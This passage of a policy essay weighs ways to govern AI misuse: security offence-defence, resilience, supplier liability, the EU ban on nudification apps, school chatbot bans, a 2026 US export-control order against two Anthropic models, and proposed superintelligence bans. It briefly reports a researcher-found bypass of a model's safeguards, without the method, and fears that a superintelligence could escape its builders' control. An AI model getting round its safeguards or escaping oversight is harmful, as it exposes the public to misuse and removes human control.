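Other bottlenecks may take its place. A propagandist needs accounts that look genuine, and Anderljung and Hazell mention that a social network could require identification or charge a small fee. A fraudster needs a way to receive the money, which gives banks a chance to intervene. Card companies already invest in preventing fraud because American law lets cardholders dispute any charge above $50 that a thief makes.

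Intimate images are harder to stop at this stage. A social network can block a picture, but that doesn't undo the harm if the classmate's friends have already seen it in a private chat. Job losses and weaker learning involve no misuse to interrupt.

### Finding flaws faster than people repair them

Outside the model, the main protection against hacking is the target's defences. The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with preventing the attack. A new tool shifts the balance towards offence if successful attacks become easier or more common once both attackers and defenders have adopted it.

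*Identifying and Mitigating the Security Risks of Generative AI*, a 2023 account of a workshop at Google, left open whether AI would favour attackers or defenders and predicted several years of uncertainty. One argument that defenders will eventually win is that a program has a limited number of flaws. If it is possible to write code without any, then once a defender has fixed them all, even a better attacker has no flaws left to exploit.

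Software is most at risk before defenders have repaired nearly all its flaws. In an invented example, a defender has repaired 80% of a program's flaws, and an attacker finds ten of the original flaws at random. The chance that at least one is still unrepaired is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If the defender had repaired 99%, the chance would be about 10%, and it would rise only to 18% if a better model helped the attacker find 20 flaws. So the same improvement in AI can favour attackers while many flaws remain and defenders once few do.

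Finding a flaw doesn't reduce an attacker's chances until the flaw is repaired, and in 2026 flaws were found much faster than they were repaired. In the eight weeks to November 2, Anthropic's public ledger of flaws in open-source software gained about 215 findings a day and roughly two repairs a week. Even if the ledger recorded only one repair in ten, findings outnumbered repairs by almost 80 to 1.

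These figures do not show that attackers are winning. Many findings are minor or mistaken, and attackers can't use a recorded flaw they haven't found.

Defences also protect people unevenly. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report on security risks from AI, predicted that governments and large companies would adopt new defences first, because they have the most to lose. Small businesses, poorer states and individuals would depend on protection that was built into ordinary products or cost very little. Most people who use a spam filter, for example, never had to choose or install it. A clinic whose old computer no longer receives updates does not benefit from a security fix issued to everyone else.

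### The case for societal resilience

Societal resilience is society's ability to withstand harm, limit the damage and recover. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) argues that restricting AI capabilities becomes less practical as more developers acquire them, and that restrictions also block beneficial uses. It therefore recommends that society also build resilience, to reduce the damage a capability does once it has spread. Society can avoid harmful uses, defend against them or remedy their effects. With election manipulation, for example, a law could discourage people from making fake videos, voters could learn to doubt them, and officials could plan how to correct a false report on polling day.

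Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that restrictions can make society more fragile. If restrictions leave powerful AI with only a few companies, a failure at one of them affects many people, and fewer outsiders can study the technology or build defences. They prefer measures that would help however AI develops, such as better software security and stronger public institutions.

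Resilience often takes nothing away from users, so a researcher, for example, loses no access to virology. A hospital that keeps backups can recover from an attack whether the attacker used a hosted model, an open-weight one or no AI at all. Gronvall argues on similar grounds for spending more on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in a natural pandemic as well as a deliberate one.

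Defence is weaker against rare, very large harms. People improve spam filters and fraud checks because they see thousands of failures a day, but they may get no practice at stopping an engineered pandemic before a real one, so their defences might have to work the first time. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) says that developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled attack as a credible concern.

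The speed of the response matters too. Suppose an outbreak starts with 100 cases and doubles every five days. Health officials who respond 30 days sooner face a sixty-fourth as many cases. But if nothing else slowed the outbreak, there would be more than 100 million cases by day 100, so even a vaccine developed in 100 days would arrive late. The first COVID-19 vaccines took about eleven months. Detection, masks and clean indoor air would have to slow the disease until a vaccine was ready, and governments would have to pay for them years before anyone knew they were needed.

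*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) uses COVID-19 as a stress test of biological monitoring and examines how the existing systems failed. It covers detection, response and identifying who is responsible, as well as DNA screening and the risks of general-purpose models. That combination makes sense because resilience is a good reason to allow more uses of AI where attacks are frequent and survivable, but not to drop every restriction where one attack could kill millions.

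### From video recorders to internet providers

The last stage of the Misuse Chain includes making somebody pay for the harm. The person who misused the model is the obvious choice, but they may be unknown, abroad or too poor to pay. The alternative is to charge the company that supplied the model, and people have long asked whether suppliers of dual-use products should be liable in this way.

The best-known American answer comes from copyright law. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued Sony because people used its Betamax video recorder to copy television programmes. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that a company is not liable merely for selling copying equipment that is capable of substantial noninfringing uses. Many people recorded a programme only to watch it later, which the court considered lawful. In *Grokster* (2005), the court added that a company can still be liable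 if it encourages people to infringe.

In March 2026 the court applied these cases to an internet provider, Cox Communications, and ruled in its favour. More than 50 record labels had sued Cox because its subscribers shared music illegally. Cox said it might have had to pay as much as $1.5 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *US Supreme Court Backs Cox in Fight Over Pirated Music* (2026). Sony's music company was among the plaintiffs, and it lost partly because of the precedent Sony had won in the 1984 case about the recorder.

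All nine justices sided with Cox. Under the Court's test, quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*, a provider is liable only if it "intended that the provided service be used for infringement". The labels could prove intent by showing that Cox had encouraged infringement or had sold a service tailored to it. Showing that Cox kept serving customers it knew were infringing was not enough. Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but would have kept other grounds for liability, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

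This rule separates lawful suppliers from unlawful ones by their intentions, not by what their products can do. It would favour the supplier of a general-purpose model, which has many lawful uses. It would count against the supplier of an app built to undress people in photographs. Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* suggests that the rule may have implications for generative AI services.

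The reasoning carries over to AI only in part:

- *Cox* is about copyright. A hospital that lost its systems to an AI-assisted attack would more likely sue for negligence, and would then have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, not that it wanted the attack.
- A video recorder copies what its owner chooses, and an internet provider carries other people's data. A model can write the exploit itself, which makes its supplier look more like a participant.
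- Sony had no control over a recorder after selling it. The developer of an open-weight model is in much the same position, but a company that hosts its model can refuse a request or close an account.

### Suing the developer

Negligence claims against AI developers face obstacles. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that most American tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, deals with physical harm, and that lawyers have struggled to define how careful a software developer has to be. Developers also disclaim liability in their contracts with users, but these contracts don't bind strangers, who would make up most of the victims of a cyberattack or pandemic.

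Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued on the legal website Lawfare that the threat of lawsuits can make developers more careful, but that liability should mainly fill gaps until proper regulation exists. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. A developer who had to pay for harm would look for the cheapest way to reduce it, and regulators would not have to identify that method in advance. LawAI adds that liability does little to encourage safety research, because a company that pays for a discovery shares the benefits with every competitor.

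Liability works worst for the largest harms, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a 1% risk each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $500 million a year. It would have no financial reason to spend $1 billion a year on a safeguard that removed the whole risk. Compulsory insurance would help only if the price depended on safety. When the US government provided cover for nuclear power plants, it based its fees on each plant's power output, so more careful operators did not pay less.

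### Gans's model of liability

The economist Joshua Gans asks how much liability is best when a supplier can't separate attackers from everyone else. Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026) reproduces the summary of his theoretical model. AI providers sell the same input at the same price to productive users, attackers and defenders. Greater liability raises that price, which has several effects:

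1. Attackers and defenders both buy less. If they cut back in proportion, attacks succeed as often as before, but the two sides waste fewer resources on their contest.
2. Victims who expect compensation spend less on defending themselves, so attacks become more profitable.
3. Some productive users decide that the input is no longer worth the price.

Liability can therefore increase harm and still leave society better off. The figures here are invented, for a target that loses $1 million if an attack succeeds:

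| | No liability | With liability |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the attack succeeds | 30% | 36% |
| Expected harm | $300,000 | $360,000 |
| Resources spent on attack and defence | $400,000 | $250,000 |
| Value of productive work lost | $0 | $50,000 |
| Total cost | $700,000 | $660,000 |

Harm rises by $60,000, but the total cost falls by $40,000. If the higher price had shut out $100,000 of productive work instead of $50,000, the total would have been $710,000 and liability would have done more harm than good. The higher price shuts out users whose work is worth only a little more than they pay for the AI, such as students or small charities, but it would hardly affect a bank.

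The answer changes if providers can add guardrails that stop attackers without affecting productive users. When many providers compete, it is best for society if they all use guardrails, but each has a reason to drop them when liability is low. High liability can keep the guardrails in place if there are enough productive users. If the law requires every provider to use guardrails, liability becomes redundant. With a single provider, zero liability is sometimes best when there are many productive users. All this assumes guardrails more precise than those that existed in 2026 for penetration testing or virology.

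A companion paper, *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), considers a bank and an attacker who search the bank's software for the same flaws. The bank gets the AI model first, which gives it time to make repairs, and its liability for breaches determines how hard it works in that time. But an attacker who expects the repairs will hurry, so full liability can make the bank spend more on extra defence than that defence saves. A longer head start justifies more liability, because the bank can do more while the attacker is still locked out. But it also keeps everyone else waiting for the model, and if they lose enough by waiting, a shorter head start with less liability is better.

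Both models are theoretical, and Gans's conclusions depend on who bears the loss. A target is less careful if the AI provider will compensate it, whereas a bank is more careful if it is liable for its own breaches. In November a White House task force recommended easing the pressure that comes from liability. It asked federal agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report flaws and attacks in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026). Companies might then fix their systems less urgently, but other defenders would hear about attacks sooner.

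## Banning a use, a model or a line of development

Liability makes AI cost more but leaves it on sale, while a ban takes something away from everyone it covers, whatever they would pay to keep it. Strictly, a ban forbids an activity with no way to get permission. A licensing rule forbids it only to people without official approval. A pause is a ban that ends on a set date or when some condition is met. A condition of sale lets a company sell its product only after it does something, such as adding a filter. Headline writers call all of these bans, and most real cases combine them.

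Bans also differ in how much they remove:

| What the ban removes | Example | What stays legal |
|---|---|---|
| One use | The EU's ban on making intimate images of real people without their consent | Other pictures from the same image model |
| Use in one setting | School bans in New York and Los Angeles | The same chatbots at home |
| One model | The American order of June 2026 against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Every other model |
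| A line of development | A prohibition on superintelligence | Existing models and many new ones |

A ban on one use works only if somebody can recognise that use. Bans on a whole model or line of development depend less on this. A school that bans chatbots doesn't have to tell a pupil who is cheating from one who is studying, and a government that bans a model doesn't have to identify its criminal users. But these broader bans also take more away from people who were doing no harm.

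### Apps that undress people in photographs

The EU's AI Act has prohibited eight practices since February 2025. They include scoring people on their social behaviour and reading the emotions of workers or pupils from their faces. The second ban depends on the setting, so a shop may still use the same software on its customers if it follows other rules.

On December 2, 2026 the list grew. It now covers AI systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. In the European Parliament's *AI Act*, an announcement of the vote, Michael McNamara, who helped steer the law through Parliament, called it "an outright ban on AI nudification apps". The text of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is more selective. A company may not sell a system in either of these cases:

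- Making such images is the system's intended purpose.
- Such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result, users can get them without much technical work, and the company has not added adequate safeguards.

An undressing app is therefore banned, while a general image generator can stay on the market if its safeguards are good enough. Lawmakers left developers free to build the underlying capability. A user breaks the rule only by setting out to make the forbidden images, so someone who edits holiday photos with a badly protected generator hasn't broken it.

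The law also addresses Narayanan and Kapoor's point that a model cannot determine whether the person in a picture consented. The European Union expects a company that sells a system for making intimate images to obtain consent from the person shown and to be able to prove it. The ban doesn't cover cartoons, medical simulations or edits that expose nothing new. Few lawful users lose anything, so this is one of the best-targeted restrictions on AI, at least as written.

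Enforcement is harder. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, national authorities and the EU's AI Office share responsibility for it, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps out of their app stores, search results and social networks. It also published draft guidelines on the ban, which are open for comment until January 8, 2027, so companies must comply before the guidelines are final.

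*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most visited undressing sites were still open to users in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban began. The sites drew 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide total. Their main concession to the law seems to be a box that users tick to confirm they have consent. Mantzarlis and a colleague tested ten sites by uploading a photorealistic picture of a woman or man who does not exist. None of the sites rejected the picture because of its content, and six showed a nude version for free.

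That test does not prove the sites broke the law, because the ban protects identifiable people and the picture showed nobody real. The investigators could not ethically upload a real person's photograph without consent. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators will need either to see how the sites process pictures or to let testers use real photographs that people have donated for testing.

One site, which operates under Estonian law, appears to have closed, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). Austria's Green party, Grüne (2026), complained that the country had not yet named an authority to enforce the ban. Ireland, where Google and Meta have their European headquarters, had set up its AI office only five months earlier. Researchers can't tell much from a single day about what the ban will achieve in a year, but the October visits give them a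 baseline.

Closing a site also leaves the model it used available. At least two of the sites sent pictures to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and anyone can download such a model and open another site. A European watchdog tested nine leading image tools on Hugging Face, and seven undressed a woman in response to a plain request (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). The new law appears to cover tools like these, since their users need no technical skill. But for open-weight releases it requires only corrective measures that are reasonable given how the developer distributes the system, and a developer cannot correct copies that people have already downloaded.

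Much of the enforcement will therefore probably fall on companies that don't build or run the models. Sexual deepfake sites rely on mainstream firms such as Cloudflare and Google to operate. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) propose legal duties for app stores, payment companies, website hosts and the registrars that sell web addresses. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 46 women and four men to sexual deepfakes, though for most of them the evidence was a search record or a page offering an undressing tool. Eight members, all women, appeared in fake images that were still online.

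America and Britain have relied more on removing the images. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images, real or AI-generated, without the subject's consent, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. Britain has a 48-hour rule too. Shultz and colleagues note that the EU sets no fixed deadline, but they also object to relying on removal, because it comes after the harm and leaves victims to find the images themselves. Removal rules and bans on the tools work better together, since a ban will miss some tools.

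### Chatbots at school

New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest American school districts, announced bans on student use of generative AI in September 2026, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students.

Neither ban makes any model illegal. A district controls its own computers, networks and classrooms, and can punish pupils who break its rules, but it has little control over how they use their phones at home. In an earlier attempt, New York's education department blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023 and dropped the restriction four months later. Blocking AI in 2026 is harder than blocking one website, because search engines and word processors have AI built in.

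The bans are too recent for anyone to know whether pupils learn more under them. A ban enforced only at school could even take away the uses that help pupils and leave the ones that harm them, because teachers could no longer supervise good exercises with a chatbot, but pupils could still paste essay questions into one at home.

Researchers could compare the supervised test results of pupils just below and just above New York's age limit, before and after September, to see whether the two groups diverge.

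### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Tuesday, June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted security partners. On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told White House officials that its researchers had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning.

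Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, the government gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic did not do so, and at 5:21 p.m. a letter arrived placing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable.

The letter did not tell Anthropic to shut the models down. It barred access by foreign nationals, and the rule turned into a total ban in several steps:

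1. Once a product is under export control, giving it to a foreigner abroad is an export and needs a federal licence.
2. Giving it to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export too. The law firm Steptoe explains that this is called a "deemed export", because officials treat it as an export to the person's home country.
3. Anthropic therefore could not comply by blocking foreign internet addresses. It needed to know each user's citizenship.
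4. Many people reach a model through their employer's software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that the controls could apply to any internal tool or automated agent that passes requests to the model on a foreign employee's behalf.
5. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It switched both models off for everyone, including Americans whom the order did not cover.

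This licensing rule was in effect a ban. A company that had checked its customers' passports might have kept its American users. Even then, nationality would have been a poor way to separate attackers from defenders, because American criminals would have kept access while British hospitals lost it. Anthropic was already voluntarily blocking users in hostile countries.

The government had reasons for moving fast. An official told Axios that no other model was as dangerous as Mythos, and that any model at that level should go through the administration first so that the government could prepare its defences. Another source faulted Anthropic for a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have come if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, agreed with the administration and worried about the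 models' reach into federal and financial systems. Anthropic itself had described Mythos as too dangerous for general release, and the security researcher Peter Girnus, quoted by Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, said that a government will eventually believe a company that keeps describing its product as a munition.

Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It argued that the bypass was narrow, that other public models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do what Amazon had got Fable to do, and that no developer could make a model immune to bypasses. It wrote that the government's standard would stop all releases of frontier models if applied to everyone. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block an unsafe release, but the letter had given no details of the danger,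 and Anthropic wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

Security experts were mostly on the company's side. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, and nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by June 16, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Signatories included executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* notes that they did not deny that the models could find flaws and write working exploits. They argued that other models could do the same, so the order had taken the best tools from defenders without taking much from attackers. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that policy binds defenders but not attackers.

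They also feared that if companies expected to be punished for models that find flaws, they might remove that ability, which defenders need. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, had read Amazon's report and thought the response was far out of proportion to it. In her view, no fix could satisfy the government without making the model less useful for defence.

The experts' claim about lost tools is stronger for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5. Even before the government's order, Fable's filters sent a good deal of ordinary security work to a weaker model, which stayed available throughout. The vetted partners who used Mythos 5 lost more than security teams using Fable did, although the order did not name the earlier Mythos Preview and Anthropic said its other models were unaffected.

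On June 26, officials let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first because Anthropic knew who its users were. Officials lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Anthropic had meanwhile trained the stricter classifier described earlier. By Anthropic's account, the Commerce Department's AI testers examined both the old and the new safeguards and judged them extraordinarily strong. If the testers thought that of the old safeguards, the case for the order was weak.

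It is fairer to judge the officials on what they knew on June 12. A reported bypass in the most capable hacking model on sale might have been the first sign of a much broader problem, and a suspension of a few days to find out, with stated reasons, would have been a defensible precaution. That doesn't explain why the controls lasted 18 days, when the company could show within hours that older models did the same thing, or why they depended on citizenship.

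Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. A person familiar with the matter described it to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime", since no company will now want to surprise the White House. Anthropic has promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating bypasses. It would score how much more a bypass lets a user do than existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill an attacker needs to exploit it, and how easily others can find it. The bypass Amazon discovered would presumably have scored low on the first two. With such a scale, a government could at least have asked how serious the bypass was before turning to a ban. But companies would be rating their own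 failures unless somebody else did the scoring.

### Prohibiting superintelligence

Dean Ball, the policy writer who criticised the order, told his followers that people who fear human extinction from AI might welcome it because it could slow the technology down. If it did, it was a clumsy way to do so, because the order removed a finished model but left every developer free to train the next one. Proposals to ban development would generally stop developers from training new models but leave existing ones in use.

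The best-known call to ban a line of AI development is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that such AI can be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports building it. More than 100,000 people have signed the statement, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

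The statement asks for a pause with no set end date, because it names conditions for ending the prohibition. The institute's earlier letter, in March 2023, had asked developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the leading companies did not stop. The statement does not specify how anyone would recognise a project to build superintelligence before it succeeded. It could not settle that in a few dozen words, and a shorter text was easier for such a varied group to sign.

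*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 treaty plan associated with the campaign group ControlAI, would prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a more detailed treaty proposal. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². The coalition would track AI chips and require anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, to keep them where inspectors can check them. It would also forbid research that brings superintelligence closer.

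Under supervision, researchers could still train models like those in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment. But the treaty's limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and developers exceeded it years ago. People could keep using existing AI applications, but nobody could train a new model as large as the ones those applications use.

Filters and vetting try to separate the harmful things a model can do from the beneficial ones, whereas a halt at the frontier keeps existing systems and stops the development of more advanced ones. Its supporters argue that most of the danger lies in systems nobody has built yet, while existing models, which companies and hospitals have barely begun to use, can still provide a great deal of benefit. Narrower new systems, such as Aguirre's tools, could add more.

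The argument that a halt would preserve existing benefits is correct, but it can make the loss look smaller than it is. In an invented example, AI provides 100 units of benefit this year, and without a halt that yearly benefit would grow by 30 units each year. Over five years it would provide 800 units, compared with 500 if a halt froze it at today's level. When development resumed, people would still be 120 units a year behind where they would have been without the halt, until they caught up. New uses for old models would shrink both losses.

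A halt would also leave existing dangers in place. Mythos 5.2 can already write exploits, and criminals can already download capable open-weight models, so a ban on superintelligence would do little to reduce fraud or hacking.

### Cures, rivals and hidden computers

A person with an incurable disease may die during the halt, and MIRI and Aguirre both think the halt is worth such losses. Whether they are right depends on how much it reduces the risk. Suppose a ten-year halt delays treatments that would have saved a million lives a year. Ten million people would die, out of about eight billion. Counting only people alive today, the expected lives saved would equal the lives lost if the halt lowered the chance of human extinction by an eighth of a percentage point. If AI would instead have prevented half of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, the halt would have to lower that chance by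 nearly 4 percentage points.

MIRI's researchers think extinction is very likely without a halt, so they would consider either threshold easily met, while someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible or easy to control would consider neither met. The case for a halt also depends on how far it would lower the risk in the end. A ten-year halt in which nobody learned to control superintelligence would only postpone the risk, so the benefit depends on what researchers do with the time, and the treaty's limits on research could hinder them.

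Another objection is that a country that stops will lose to one that does not. This is a serious argument against a single government or company stopping alone. The treaty proposals accept it, so they begin with the United States and China together. Whether the two would keep such an agreement depends on whether they think a superintelligence could be controlled. If both think it would escape whoever built it, neither gains by cheating, and each has a reason to help detect cheating. If either thinks it could control the system and so dominate the other, it will be tempted to cheat however good the treaty is. MIRI's proposal concedes that the political will for its agreement does not yet exist.

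Some bans are easier to enforce than others. A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make, and a data centre that uses a conspicuous amount of electricity, so it is easier to find than an undressing site, which somebody can reopen at a new web address in an afternoon. A hidden cluster of 16 H100 chips, running at a typical 40% of full speed, would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

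But the limit protects less as methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds a year, as in the earlier example, then after two years the same cluster could do those five years' work in about seven months. MIRI would therefore restrict research as well as chips. Inspectors can count chips, but a few people with a whiteboard may be able to come up with a better training method. This part of the treaty would be the hardest to enforce and the most intrusive, since the same method might also reduce the computation needed to train a medical model.

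A ban on a use can also work with incomplete enforcement in a way that a ban on a line of development may not. The EU will probably prevent a lot of abuse if it closes nine in ten undressing sites. A treaty against superintelligence may prevent nothing if even one project continues, because its supporters believe one is enough to cause the harm they fear.

### Anthropic holds back its next models

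On November 30, 2026, Anthropic imposed a milder restriction on itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to work on security and alignment. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to research how to make models more capable. Amodei said no incident prompted the training delay.

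Of these, the pause on release is the stronger evidence on whether AI's harms can be separated from its benefits. Anthropic has users it has vetted, several generations of classifiers and a commercial reason to sell its best model, yet it still doubts that its filters could keep a stronger model's harmful capabilities from the public. Like the *Statement on Superintelligence*, the pause has an end condition, but the company that wants to sell the model also decides when its filters are good enough. Customers keep the models they have, so they lose only the improvement.

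The delay in training is unlikely to change much by itself. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's six-week delay would have such a small effect because the company is continuing research on a smaller scale and its competitors have not stopped. The forecasters would need to redo their estimate if another leading developer announced a delay.
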